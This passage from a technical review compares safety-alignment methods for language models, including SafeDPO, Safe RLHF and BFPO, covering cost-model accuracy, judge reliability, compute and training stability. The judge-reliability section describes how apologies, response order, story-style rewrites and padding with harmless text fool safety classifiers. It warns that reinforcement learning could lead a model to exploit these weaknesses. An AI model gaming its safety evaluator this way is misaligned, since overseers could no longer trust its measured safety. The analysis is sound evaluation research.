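The two columns also limit how often a response could have been both safe and helpful. At least 0.868 + 0.570 − 1, or 43.8%, of SFT's responses must have been labeled both helpful and unsafe. At most 43.0% were both helpful and safe, compared with at least 44.2% for SafeDPO and at least 42.9% for Safe RLHF. SFT's lead in helpfulness therefore comes from harmful answers, and the two constrained methods roughly match or beat SFT in how often they produce responses that are both helpful and safe.

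### Testing the cost models against human labels

Changing the evaluator shows whether results agree but not which evaluator is right. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* compares cost models directly with human labels. Its method, CS-RLHF, uses a cost model trained on safe and unsafe labels, without rankings. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that Safe RLHF's cost model is sensitive to words such as "dangerous" even in harmless responses.

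In one test, both cost models classified 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF test data. The Safe RLHF cost model identified all 534 unsafe responses but also classified 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe. The CS-RLHF cost model identified 526 of the unsafe responses and misclassified only 22 of the safe ones.

In another test, the Safe RLHF policy answered 1,000 prompts from the paper's own test set, which includes jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request). Human experts confirmed that at least 714 of the responses were safe. The Safe RLHF cost model accepted only 94 responses, 86 of which were safe, so it rejected at least 628 safe ones.

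On XSTest, the researchers counted how many of Safe RLHF's responses each evaluator labeled correct. A correct response answers a safe prompt or refuses an unsafe one.

| Evaluator | Correct on 250 safe prompts | Correct on 200 unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF cost model | 18 | 14 |
| CS-RLHF cost model | 225 | 187 |
| Human experts | 221 | 179 |

These results are unlikely to apply to every Safe RLHF cost model. If they did, most of the comparisons in this field would be worthless. The cost model in the first test classified 57.8% of responses correctly, while Dai and colleagues reported 95.62% for their first-round cost model and 85.83% for the unified one. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, the version 1.0 and unified cost models each accepted about nine in ten of Safe RLHF's responses. The cost model tested here accepted fewer than one in ten, even though experts considered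 most of them safe. A fault in the setup, such as a wrong threshold or input format, is a better explanation than sensitivity to keywords alone.

The paper's theoretical argument has a similar weakness. It claims that ranking can push a safe response above zero cost because the number of comparisons grows faster than the number of responses. In its example, a very safe response has a cost of $C_1=-0.9$, and $N$ comparisons rank a second safe response, with cost $C_2$, as more harmful. The paper gives the second response only $K$ safety-label terms, where $K$ is the number of responses:

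$$-N\log\sigma(C_2-C_1)-K\log\sigma(-C_2)$$

With five responses, $N$ is twice $K$, and the best value of $C_2$ is about 0.1, which counts as unsafe. But Safe RLHF's loss includes a safety-label term for both responses in every pair, so the second term should also have weight $N$. The best value of $C_2$ is then $C_1/2$, or −0.45, and the response stays safe.

Another example in the appendix puts the safe response where the more harmful one belongs in Safe RLHF's loss. As a result, the paper reports a loss of 12.2 for costs that are in the right order, when the correct loss would be only 0.44. A cost model trained with this mistake would be poor, because its ranking term would conflict with its safety labels, but it's unclear whether the tested model was trained that way.

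The paper's training experiment is more useful. The researchers replaced the cost model in Safe RLHF's Lagrangian training with theirs and tested the resulting policies on 200 jailbreak prompts from JailbreakBench. The share of responses that people judged safe rose from 57.0% to 71.0%. Under WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, it rose from 53.0% to 68.0%. The cost model can therefore affect both the actual and the measured safety of a policy trained online. If the original cost model was faulty, though, the gain would be smaller in a Safe RLHF pipeline whose cost model already worked.

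### How reliable safety judges are

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 language models as safety judges, including three from the GPT-4 family, on 2,303 pairs of responses that people had compared for safety. The judges agreed with the majority human verdict in only 62% to 71% of cases.

In one experiment, the researchers added only an apology to the start of a response and asked the judge to compare it with the original. The two should tie, but GPT-4 Turbo favored the apologetic version almost every time. In a more realistic test with responses from two different models, adding an apology to all of one model's responses raised its win rate by 15 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Changing the order of the two responses shifted win rates by up to 29 points, depending on the judge.

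Both effects could matter for SafeDPO. Counting ties as half, it won 60.8% of GPT-5.1's harmlessness comparisons with Safe RLHF, 10.8 points above an even split. Kim and colleagues don't report swapping the order in which the judge saw the responses or counting the apologies in them. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant didn't test GPT-5.1, so its biases may be smaller than those they measured. SafeDPO also led when GPT-4 evaluated responses one at a time, which avoids the order effect.

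Combining judges helps somewhat. The most robust jury that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested combined three models, chosen partly because their biases offset one another, but apologies and response order still affected its verdicts.

Specialized safety classifiers can also fail when only the style of a response changes. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) rewrote 100 responses in different styles while preserving their meaning. A human annotator's labels barely changed. But when the responses read like stories, the HarmBench classifier missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. WildGuard's miss rate rose from 2% to 12%, while LLaMA Guard's did not rise. Only 50 of the responses were harmful, so HarmBench's increase amounts to 12 responses. The increase still weakens the evidence for BFPO, whose safety results rely heavily on that classifier.

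Eiras and colleagues also surrounded harmful responses with harmless text, and WildGuard then classified every harmful response as safe. The attack was deliberate, but reinforcement learning against a similar classifier could lead a model to exploit such weaknesses without anyone intending it. An online method therefore needs a final evaluator that differs from the cost model used in training.

Even the wording of the judge's instructions can change the results. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and used each version to judge the same responses from six models. Across these versions, DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Much of this variation came from rewordings that kept the same structure and framing.

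The models' order was more stable. The safest and least safe models almost never changed places with the others, while models with similar scores often did. Much of the variation also came from copyright questions, whose harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. Copyright isn't among the 14 harm categories in the Safe RLHF data, so Zhang's results suggest that changing the instructions could move harmful rates on the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts by a few points. That is about the size of SafeDPO's lead under GPT-4, but a change in wording would usually move both methods in the same direction.

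Giving a judge a more precise definition may not solve the problem. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but seldom changed their verdicts when given a safety definition that conflicted with them. If the same applies to definitions of helpfulness, telling a judge to ignore harm when rating helpfulness may have little effect.

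A small amount of human labelling could resolve much of the remaining uncertainty about how large the 7.9-point gap really is. The unified cost model gave SafeDPO's and Safe RLHF's responses different safety labels on only 81 prompts. Several annotators could label those 162 responses without knowing which method wrote them. They could also label a sample of responses to the other prompts, to check for errors that affect both methods.

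Chittepu and colleagues found Safe RLHF ahead of SafeDPO, probably because they trained the models differently from Kim and colleagues. The choice of evaluator doesn't explain the finding, since they also used the unified models, and judging with GPT-4o-mini gave the same result. The table below covers only the models that Kim and colleagues trained.

| Evaluator | Safer method | More helpful method | SFT's helpfulness |
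|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 models | Safe RLHF on average harmlessness; SafeDPO on harmless ratio | Safe RLHF, by a wide margin | Below both |
| Unified models | SafeDPO | SafeDPO, by a very small margin | Below both |
| GPT-4, one response at a time | SafeDPO | SafeDPO | Below both |
| GPT-4, compared with SFT under three sets of instructions | SafeDPO under all three | SafeDPO under all three | Below both |
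| GPT-5.1, direct comparison | SafeDPO | SafeDPO | Not tested |
| GPT-5.1, both responses safe | Not applicable | SafeDPO, by a smaller margin | Not tested |
| Five human annotators | No clear difference | No clear difference | Above both |

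## Compute, memory and labels

SafeDPO takes far less compute to train than Safe RLHF. Kim and colleagues timed both methods on a machine with 16 A100 GPUs.

| Stage | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model training | 1,121.3 seconds | None |
| Cost model training | 1,121.9 seconds | None |
| Policy training | 32,957.1 seconds | 1,388.2 seconds |
| Total | 35,200.3 seconds | 1,388.2 seconds |

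Safe RLHF took about 9.8 hours and SafeDPO about 23 minutes, a ratio of 25 to 1. For policy training alone, the ratio is 24 to 1. Multiplying by the number of GPUs gives 156 GPU-hours for Safe RLHF and 6 for SafeDPO.

### Where the time goes

Safe RLHF generates new responses at every training step, which is slow because a language model needs a separate pass through the network to write each token. DPO trains on existing responses, so it can process each one in a single pass. SafeDPO removes the generation, the critics and the two scoring models, which leaves only the policy updates.

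Kim and colleagues attribute much of Safe RLHF's training time to the repeated generation and scoring, but they give one figure for the whole policy stage, so the share of each part is unknown. Training the reward and cost models takes only 6% of the total, so a developer who reused released scoring models, as Liu and colleagues did for C-DPO, would save little time on Safe RLHF. Training those two models still took 1.6 times as long as SafeDPO's entire run.

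Liang and colleagues found a similar ratio with Llama-3.1-8B on eight H100 GPUs, which are newer and faster. They report 19 hours for Safe RLHF, 31 for Reward Soup, 1 each for BFPO and DPO-safe-first, and 4 for their preference vectors, which require four DPO models. Because they round to whole hours, Safe RLHF could have taken anywhere from about 12 to 39 times as long as BFPO.

Liang and colleagues report in their appendix that the preference vectors took about 4 GPU-hours, which conflicts with 4 hours on eight GPUs, or 32 GPU-hours. The larger figure is more plausible. Kim and colleagues trained for three epochs on about 27,000 pairs, while Liang and colleagues trained for two epochs on 73,900, so each of their runs processed 1.8 times as much data. At SafeDPO's speed on A100s, one such DPO run would take about 11 GPU-hours. The larger total works out to eight H100 GPU-hours per run, which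 fits that estimate. The smaller total works out to one, which would require each H100 to be 11 times as fast as an A100.

### What the 25-to-1 ratio leaves out

Both methods in the SafeDPO experiment started from the same supervised fine-tuned model, and the timings exclude that fine-tuning. In the BFPO experiments, Zhang and colleagues spent about six hours on supervised fine-tuning and another six on preference training. If SafeDPO's two stages also took equal time, including the shared stage would cut the ratio of training times from 25 to about 13.

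Memory limited Safe RLHF to a batch size of 8, which probably also slowed it down. A GPU can usually generate many responses at once in little more time than a few, so small batches waste some of its capacity. Safe RLHF might therefore run faster on GPUs with more memory, but there are no timings with a larger batch, so the size of any speedup is unknown.

The timings also exclude the search for good settings. For Safe RLHF, Kim and colleagues list the learning rate and number of epochs for the scoring models, the critics' learning rate, the weight on the original fine-tuning examples, PPO's clipping range, the cost threshold, and the starting value and learning rate of λ. SafeDPO adds only the margin Δ to the settings of ordinary DPO, but DPO's own β, learning rate and number of epochs may also need tuning. Helpfulness fell at Δ = 50, and Kim and colleagues recommend values up to 10.

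The gap in training hours grows with each trial run. With ten trials each, Safe RLHF's policy training would take almost four days and SafeDPO's less than four hours. This may be why research groups sweep the settings of offline methods but run Safe RLHF once.

### Six networks and two

Safe RLHF's training loop uses six networks and SafeDPO's uses two. A network in training needs much more memory than a frozen one, because the optimizer stores extra numbers for every parameter. With a common setup that takes 16 bytes per parameter for a network in training and 2 for a frozen one, a model with seven billion parameters needs about 112 GB or 14 GB. If all the networks are that size, the totals are

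$$\text{Safe RLHF: } 3\times112+3\times14=378\text{ GB}, \qquad \text{SafeDPO: } 112+14=126\text{ GB}$$

Safe RLHF needs three times as much memory for its networks as SafeDPO because it has three times as many of each type. Spread evenly over 16 GPUs, this comes to about 24 GB per GPU for Safe RLHF and 8 GB for SafeDPO. Generation and the intermediate results of each training step need additional memory.

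Offline training could use even less memory. The stored responses never change, so a developer can compute the reference model's probabilities for them once and then remove that model from memory. Safe RLHF can't do this because it requires probabilities for new responses that the policy generates during training.

Training fewer models does not necessarily reduce memory use. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* counts three trained models each for Safe RLHF, C-DPO, MoCAN and PeCAN, two each for SACPO and its own PD-DPO, and one for SafeDPO. It argues that training two models instead of three saves significant memory. But C-DPO and MoCAN can finish scoring the data before policy training begins, so during policy training they need only the policy and the reference model in memory. PD-DPO also needs two models then, the policy and the helpful model. It therefore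 saves training time and storage compared with C-DPO and MoCAN, but not peak memory.

### Labels

Safe RLHF needs three kinds of human label for each pair of responses: which is more helpful, which is more harmful, and whether each is safe. Kim and colleagues point out that SafeDPO doesn't need the harmfulness comparison. This reduces the judgements per pair from four to three.

The possible saving is larger, because the helpfulness label affects SafeDPO's training only when both responses are safe. Annotators could mark safety first and skip the helpfulness comparison for all other pairs. In the first round of Safe RLHF, both responses were unsafe in about 44% of pairs, so annotators would skip at least that share of the comparisons. They would still have to mark safety, which may take the most work, since Dai and colleagues' annotators had to check 14 categories of harm.

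None of this has saved money in the published experiments, because PKU-SafeRLHF already contains all three kinds of label. But a team that collects its own data could easily spend more on labels than on computing. If renting an A100 costs £1.50 an hour, the 150 GPU-hours that SafeDPO saves are worth £225. If one annotator takes a minute per pair and earns £9 an hour, the rate in Kim and colleagues' human study, labelling 27,000 pairs once costs £4,050. Repeating that for three rounds, as the Beaver team did, would add far more to the total cost than reinforcement learning does.

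The other methods differ in which labels they use:

- C-DPO and MoCAN rely on a reward model and a cost model, so they need Safe RLHF's three kinds of label unless released models are available.
- PeCAN, SACPO and PD-DPO with a fixed λ need both comparisons but no safety marks when they train with DPO.
- BFPO needs the same two kinds of label as SafeDPO, but it also learns from helpfulness comparisons between unsafe responses.

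The full version of PD-DPO also asks people to judge new responses each time it updates λ.

### Offline methods have different prices

SafeDPO consists of a single DPO run, which took 23 minutes. Other offline methods need scoring models, newly generated responses or several runs.

| Method | Models used for scoring | Responses to generate | DPO runs for one policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-DPO | Reward and cost models | 4,000 for each λ tried | One for each λ tried |
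| MoCAN | Reward and cost models | 128,000, once | One |
| PeCAN | Two DPO models | A sample from the reference model, once | One, plus two for the scoring models |
| SACPO | None | None | Two |
| PD-DPO, fixed λ | None | None | Two |
| BFPO | None | None | One |
| SafeDPO | None | None | One |

Although MoCAN is "one-shot", it generates as many responses as 32 rounds of C-DPO. But its responses all come from the frozen reference model, so a developer can generate them in large batches, with no optimizer in memory, and reuse them to calculate λ for any safety margin, whereas C-DPO needs a new set after each run.

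PD-DPO can use one training run instead of two if a suitable helpful model already exists. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* describes this as common, given the number of good open models. However, the full algorithm retrains the policy every time it updates λ, so its compute grows in the same way as C-DPO's.

### The cost of a five-point curve

A developer needs several models to plot a trade-off curve. The table below gives estimated training times for five points on the curve, based on Kim and colleagues' timings and the assumption that every DPO run takes as long as a SafeDPO run. The estimates exclude supervised fine-tuning, evaluation and the generation that MoCAN and PeCAN need to calculate λ.

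| Method | Training for five points | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Reward and cost models, five reinforcement learning runs | 46.4 |
| PeCAN | Seven DPO runs | 2.7 |
| C-DPO with five fixed λ values, or MoCAN | Reward and cost models, five DPO runs | 2.6 |
| SACPO, or PD-DPO with fixed λ | One helpfulness run, five safety runs | 2.3 |
| SafeDPO | Five DPO runs | 1.9 |
| Preference vectors | Four DPO runs, then merging | 1.5 |
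| P-SACPO | Two DPO runs, then merging | 0.8 |

The slowest offline curve in the table takes less than a third of the time of one Safe RLHF model. C-DPO needs more compute if the developer sets five cost limits and searches for λ separately for each one. With five rounds per limit, it would need 25 DPO runs and 100,000 generated responses, and the training alone would take 10.3 hours. A developer who only wants the curve can skip that search, because every λ tried already provides a point.

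The compute needed to map the trade-off between helpfulness and safety also depends on what the tuned setting does. SafeDPO's five runs take little compute, but its margin doesn't directly control the trade-off, so the five models could perform similarly. BFPO's shift α produces a wider spread. Zhang and colleagues trained it at five values from 0.1 to 0.9, and the share of harmless responses rose from 87.39% to 96.66% while the AlpacaEval score fell from 13.61 to 7.21. At their reported six hours on four A100s per run, the sweep took about 120 GPU-hours, less than the 156 for a single Safe RLHF model in the SafeDPO experiment, although the base models and datasets differ.

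P-SACPO and the preference vectors save time by merging models, which online methods can also do. Reward Soup merges the same two models for every point, so by Liang and colleagues' timings, five points would take 31 hours, compared with 95 hours for five full Safe RLHF runs. Part of the gap between P-SACPO and Safe RLHF in the table therefore comes from merging rather than from training offline.

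### BFPO's claim of less than 10%

Zhang and colleagues say that BFPO matches the safety of labour-intensive methods with less than 10% of the computing resources and human prompting and annotation. Their evidence is a table of data sizes and training rounds, with no timings for the other methods. It lists 300,000 examples and three rounds for Beaver, and 30,000 examples and one round for BFPO. BFPO's 30,000 examples are exactly 10% of Beaver's total and exclude the 30,000 helpfulness examples on which BFPO also trained.

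The claim about compute is still plausible. BFPO's preference stage used about 24 GPU-hours, which is 15% of what Kim and colleagues measured for one round of Safe RLHF and about 5% of the total for three rounds. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different models and data, and BFPO updated only some of its network's layers.

The claim about human effort is weaker because BFPO's safety examples come from PKU-SafeRLHF, which the Safe RLHF team paid people to label. Reusing those labels saves the next team money, but it doesn't show that a safe model needs only a tenth of the annotation.

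For their shorter experiment, Zhang and colleagues report about 10 minutes of training on four A100s to make the Zephyr model safer with 1,500 prompts. This figure also leaves out the compute used to find those prompts. They had Zephyr answer 9,000 prompts twice each, ran a classifier with 13 billion parameters on the answers, and ranked the answers with another model.

### Faster reinforcement learning

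The 25-to-1 ratio applies to one implementation of PPO, and improvements on the online side could shrink it. If generation takes a share $g$ of Safe RLHF's policy training and new software makes it $s$ times as fast, the total time in seconds becomes

$$T=2243+32957\left(1-g+\frac{g}{s}\right)$$

Suppose $g$ is 80%, which is only a guess. Making generation five times as fast would cut the total to about 14,100 seconds, or 10 times SafeDPO's. Even instant generation would leave the total at about 6 times SafeDPO's, because scoring, updates and training the scoring models would still take time.

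Removing the critics would save more memory. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, has no critic and instead samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average. By the estimate above, Safe RLHF without its two critics would need 154 GB, only 22% more than SafeDPO. The freed memory could allow larger batches and speed up generation, but GRPO may need more responses per prompt than the two that Safe RLHF samples.

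Kim et al. and Liang et al. both timed Safe RLHF with PPO, so their ratios don't reflect either change. The online method RAD uses a simpler algorithm than PPO, but its experiments have no offline baseline for comparing resource use.

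## Stability across runs and the effect of fixed data

Stability can mean that λ and the average cost settle during a run, that repeated runs produce similar models, or that a finished model stays safe on prompts unlike its training prompts. A method can be stable in one of these senses but not another. The evidence on unfamiliar prompts comes mostly from plain PPO, which has no cost limit and no λ, so it applies only loosely to the PPO-Lagrangian training used in Safe RLHF.

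### How λ can overshoot

For small steps, the λ update in *Safe RLHF* is almost the same as subtracting $\alpha J_C$ from 1/λ, which gives

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_k}\approx\frac{1}{\lambda_0}-\alpha\sum_{i<k}J_C(\theta_i)$$

So λ reflects the running total of past violations. That total grows until the cost falls to the limit, which means λ peaks just as the policy becomes safe enough. The high λ then makes the policy more cautious than the limit requires. While the cost stays below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness gains weight, so the model can drift back over the limit and restart the cycle.

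Safe RLHF estimates cost with a moving average, which lags behind changes in the true cost. Suppose the cost limit is 0, the estimate gives 90% weight to its previous value and 10% to the newest batch, and the true average cost drops suddenly from 3 to −1. The estimate stays positive for another 13 steps, so λ keeps rising even though the model already meets the limit.

The update also lowers a high λ much faster than it raises a low one. With Beaver-v1's settings (λ starting at 1 and α = 0.01), a cost 1 point below the limit lowers λ from 5 to 1 in about 80 steps, while a cost 1 point above the limit takes about 400 steps to raise λ from 0.2 to 1. The later rounds used α = 0.04, which reduces these to about 20 and 100 steps but makes λ more sensitive to noise in the cost scores.

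Dividing the policy update by 1 + λ reduces these swings. When λ rises from 1 to 5, the cost term's share of the update rises only from 50% to 83%. From the second round on, Dai and colleagues also penalized large scores when they trained the reward and cost models, to stabilize training and help the models generalize. Smaller cost scores should also make the jumps in λ smaller.

### Beaver-v1's training curve

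Dai and colleagues plot λ and the moving average of cost over about 300 steps of Beaver-v1's training. They use the plot to illustrate how λ shrinks once the model meets the limit, which avoids over-optimizing for safety. But the update rule lowers λ whenever the estimated cost is under the limit, so a falling λ doesn't show that training has settled. In a settled run, λ would hold steady, and the cost would either sit at the limit or stay below it with λ close to zero.

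The plot's cost axis runs down to −6 and the limit in that round was 0, so the average cost probably fell well below the limit. Unless λ was close to zero by then, training stopped before λ had finished adjusting. The plot covers only one run, so it can't show how often λ oscillates across runs.

If λ and cost are still changing when training ends, one checkpoint could meet the cost limit while another from the same run exceeds it. The Beaver team selected which checkpoints to release, so the released models would not show such swings.

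SACPO, MoCAN and SafeDPO avoid this feedback loop, but they can't correct a badly chosen λ or margin during the run.

### Three seeds for each method

Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO and Safe RLHF with three random seeds each to check that SafeDPO's advantage was not due to chance. They scored the models with the unified reward and cost models and reported the mean and standard error.

| Method | Normalized helpfulness | Raw reward | Average cost |
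|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO | 4.38 ± 0.11 | 1.04 ± 0.06 | −6.23 ± 0.13 |
| Safe RLHF | 3.25 ± 0.54 | 0.39 ± 0.31 | −2.66 ± 0.63 |

The standard error measures uncertainty about the mean. Multiplying it by √3 gives the standard deviation between runs. For average cost, this standard deviation is 0.23 for SafeDPO and 1.10 for Safe RLHF.

Welch's test compares two means without assuming that the two groups vary equally. For cost, it gives

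$$t=\frac{-2.66-(-6.23)}{\sqrt{0.63^2+0.13^2}}\approx 5.5$$

The same calculation for helpfulness gives a t of about 2.1. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the three Safe RLHF runs, so each test has only about 2.2 degrees of freedom, and t must exceed roughly 4 to be significant at the 5% level. The p-values are about 0.03 for cost and 0.16 for helpfulness.

SafeDPO's lower cost therefore holds across seeds, although the size of the difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 6 points. The interval for the helpfulness gap runs from about −1.1 to 3.3, so three seeds are too few to tell which method is more helpful. Kim and colleagues conclude that SafeDPO's gains are robust to random initialization, which is fair for cost but too strong for helpfulness. If the true gap and spreads match these estimates, a test would need about eight runs of each method to have an 80% chance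 of confirming SafeDPO's lead in helpfulness. Each Safe RLHF run takes nearly ten hours, so such a test is feasible but not trivial.

The main comparison used a fairly good Safe RLHF run. That model scored 4.23 for helpfulness and had an average cost of −3.63, both about one standard deviation better than the three-seed mean. So the main results probably understate SafeDPO's average lead on these two measures. Kim and colleagues don't report the harmless ratio for each seed, so there is no estimate of how much the 7.9-point gap in that measure would vary with retraining.

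Three runs per method give only limited evidence that Safe RLHF's results vary more than SafeDPO's. Its variance between runs is about 24 times SafeDPO's on both measures, but two equally variable methods would produce a ratio at least that extreme, in either direction, about 8% of the time. I still expect Safe RLHF to vary more, because random differences in its early responses affect both its later training data and λ, whereas SafeDPO trains on the same stored responses whatever the seed.

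The batch size of 8 might have added to the spread, depending on what the number means. If it is the number of responses per GPU, as in Kim and colleagues' DPO settings, their 16 GPUs would process 128 responses at once, as many as the Beaver team's 8 GPUs did with 16 each. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that larger batches helped plain PPO considerably on difficult programming problems. On a dialogue task, the average reward was 0.716 with both small and large batches, so a small batch may matter less for Safe RLHF than the programming results suggest.

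### Two ways offline training can go wrong

SafeDPO's results vary little between seeds at the recommended margin, but its helpfulness fell at Δ = 50. Kim and colleagues explain this drop by how strongly each safe-unsafe pair influences training. That influence is σ(Δ − gap), where the gap is the difference in implied reward between the two responses. With Δ = 10, the influence falls to one half when the gap reaches 10, which at β = 0.1 means the log-probability of the safe response has risen by 100 relative to the unsafe one. With Δ = 50, the rise must be 500. The unsafe response becomes practically impossible long before that, yet training keeps lowering its probability at nearly full strength. These updates can no longer make the model meaningfully safer on that pair, but they still change parameters that the model needs for ordinary text. Kim and colleagues note that earlier work had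 linked this kind of update to degenerate output.

DPO can also fail without a large margin, because its loss depends only on the difference between two log ratios. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses both start with a log-probability of −40, and training lowers them to −45 and −80. With β = 0.1, the implied reward gap is 3.5. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.03, even though the preferred response becomes about 150 times less likely and the probability it lost goes to other responses.

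*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement and shows that it can be catastrophic in safety training. When DPO was used to train a model to refuse unsafe prompts, it sometimes moved probability from the preferred refusals to responses with the opposite meaning. This could make the model less safe even though every training pair favoured a refusal.

The failure arises mainly when the two responses in a pair are similar. The paper measures similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which is computed from the model's internal representations of the two responses. Filtering out pairs with high length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the loss of safety.

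For SafeDPO, the pairs most likely to cause displacement are probably those with two similar refusals, one ranked as slightly more helpful. Both responses are safe, so SafeDPO keeps the pair, and lowering the probability of one refusal may lower the other too. Responses usually differ more when one is safe and the other is unsafe. SafeDPO's harmless ratio of about 97% makes severe displacement unlikely on the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K test prompts, but milder displacement could still affect particular kinds of prompt. Tracking the log-probability of the preferred responses during training would be an easy way to check for it.

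### What the stored responses don't cover

Likelihood displacement can shift probability to responses that nobody has judged. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible responses. The reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and never produces the third. The only training pair prefers the first response to the second. A policy that gives the first response a probability of 0.1, the second zero and the third 0.9 minimizes the DPO loss.

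PPO's objective rules out that policy, because the KL penalty would be infinite for a response that the reference model never gives. Xu and colleagues use this example to prove that PPO's possible solutions are a strict subset of DPO's. The proof is about the policies that minimize each objective, which training may not find. Real language models give every response some probability, so the penalty discourages drift toward responses the reference model rarely gives but doesn't rule it out.

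In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO favoured some responses outside its data, raising the probability of one from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated responses outside the data, but the KL penalty in plain PPO kept their probabilities low.

The best argument for online training is that if a policy starts giving a new kind of harmful answer, that answer will appear in its own samples, where the KL penalty applies and a scoring model can give it a low score. An offline method keeps training on the same stored responses and may never detect the change.

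Safe RLHF gets this correction only if its cost model scores the new answer as harmful. The cost model was also trained on stored labels, so it has gaps that the policy can exploit. The full Safe RLHF pipeline reduces this problem by collecting new responses from the latest model before each round. Dai and colleagues sampled them at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.2, to include both the model's most likely answers and much more unusual ones. A single round of PPO-Lagrangian keeps the cost model fixed, so it can't correct these gaps.

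### DPO and plain PPO on Safe RLHF data

Xu and colleagues compared DPO with plain PPO on the Safe RLHF data, starting from Llama-2-7B. They merged the two sets of rankings into one, preferring the more helpful response when both were safe and the less harmful one otherwise. PPO then maximized a single reward, with no separate cost or λ. They scored the results with the released Safe RLHF reward and cost models, measuring helpfulness relative to a released Beaver model.

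| Training | Helpfulness relative to Beaver | Average cost | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca data | −2.62 | 1.50 | 41.6% |
| Plain PPO | 1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |
| DPO | −4.19 | −0.97 | 55.4% |
| Plain PPO after extra SFT | 4.47 | −12.33 | 99.6% |
| DPO after extra SFT | −1.62 | −3.50 | 71.8% |
| The same DPO, without pairs of unsafe responses | 2.46 | −4.88 | 80.8% |
| The same DPO, also without pairs of safe responses | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |

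The extra SFT used safe responses from the preference dataset, which brought the model's responses closer to the stored pairs. The extra training raised DPO's share of safe responses by 16.4 percentage points but barely changed PPO's, which was already near 100%. This supports the idea that DPO performs worse when the stored responses are unlike the model's own. It also helps explain the poor results for Liang and colleagues' DPO-safe-first, which used the same labelling rule without the extra SFT.

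Leaving out pairs of unsafe responses makes the training data equivalent to SafeDPO's, so this row is effectively SafeDPO without a margin. Plain PPO from the same starting model was 18.8 points safer than this version and scored 2.01 higher in reward. By contrast, Kim and colleagues found that SafeDPO without a margin performed about as well as Safe RLHF.

A likely reason for the difference is that Xu and colleagues' online baseline had a different goal. The merged rankings put safety first, so plain PPO learned to prefer safe responses to unsafe ones, much as SafeDPO does. PPO-Lagrangian needs only to keep the average cost under a limit. Kim and colleagues therefore changed both the goal and the training method when they compared SafeDPO with Safe RLHF. Adding plain PPO trained on SafeDPO's relabelled pairs would show how much each change matters.

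Plain PPO's lead may also partly reflect the choice of evaluator. Xu and colleagues didn't use the released scoring models in training, but PPO's reward model was trained on data from the same project and could share some of the scoring models' errors. GPT-4 gave PPO a smaller advantage over DPO on a separate dialogue dataset, preferring PPO's response in 42% of comparisons and DPO's in 30%. On competitive programming problems, where tests check the answers, PPO solved 22.4%, SFT solved 15.2%, and DPO solved none. These results make it hard to attribute PPO's advantage to evaluator errors alone, though programming ability is weak evidence about refusing harmful requests.

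The only model in these experiments trained with PPO-Lagrangian is the released Beaver, which gave safe responses 89.6% of the time. Xu and colleagues also trained models from the original LLaMA, Beaver's base. Their DPO model was safer than Beaver, at 93.1%, but scored 2.70 lower on helpfulness. Plain PPO beat Beaver on both measures, giving safe responses 98.6% of the time and scoring 0.66 higher on helpfulness. The training data and settings differed, so this doesn't show that adding a Lagrange multiplier makes PPO worse.

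### Fresh responses without reinforcement learning

Xu and colleagues also tested iterative DPO, which generates new responses, labels them with a learned reward model and runs DPO again. Each round uses the latest model as the reference. Iterative DPO is no longer offline, but it has no reinforcement learning loop, so it helps separate the benefit of new responses from that of PPO.

| Round of iterative DPO | Helpfulness relative to Beaver | Average cost | Safe responses |
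|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3.22 | −5.23 | 86.7% |
| 2 | −3.27 | −8.83 | 99.7% |
| 3 | −3.26 | −10.21 | 99.9% |
| 4 | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |

By the second round, iterative DPO was as safe as plain PPO. Fresh responses can therefore close the safety gap without reinforcement learning, at least on these prompts and with this cost model. Helpfulness hardly changed over the four rounds and stayed 7.43 points below plain PPO after the same extra SFT.

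Iterative DPO would be a useful baseline between offline and online training for the constrained methods. A group could train a model with SafeDPO, collect new responses from it, label them for safety and helpfulness, and run SafeDPO again. If the second model were much better, the fixed dataset would be the main limitation. If it were no better and PPO-Lagrangian still outperformed it, the gap would have to come from the training algorithm or its objective.

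### Unfamiliar prompts

Xu and colleagues tested their safety models on prompts from the same dataset they had trained on. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) trained LLaMA-7B on a mix of general instructions and PKU-SafeRLHF pairs, and also tested it on prompts from other datasets. They compared plain PPO with DPO, KTO and ORPO, but did not test PPO-Lagrangian. ORPO is an offline method that combines a preference loss with supervised fine-tuning and needs no reference model.

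A larger Llama model judged whether each trained model's answers were harmful by comparing each one with a safe reference answer. These are the rates of harmful answers at a sampling temperature of 1.

| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Plain PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
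| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |

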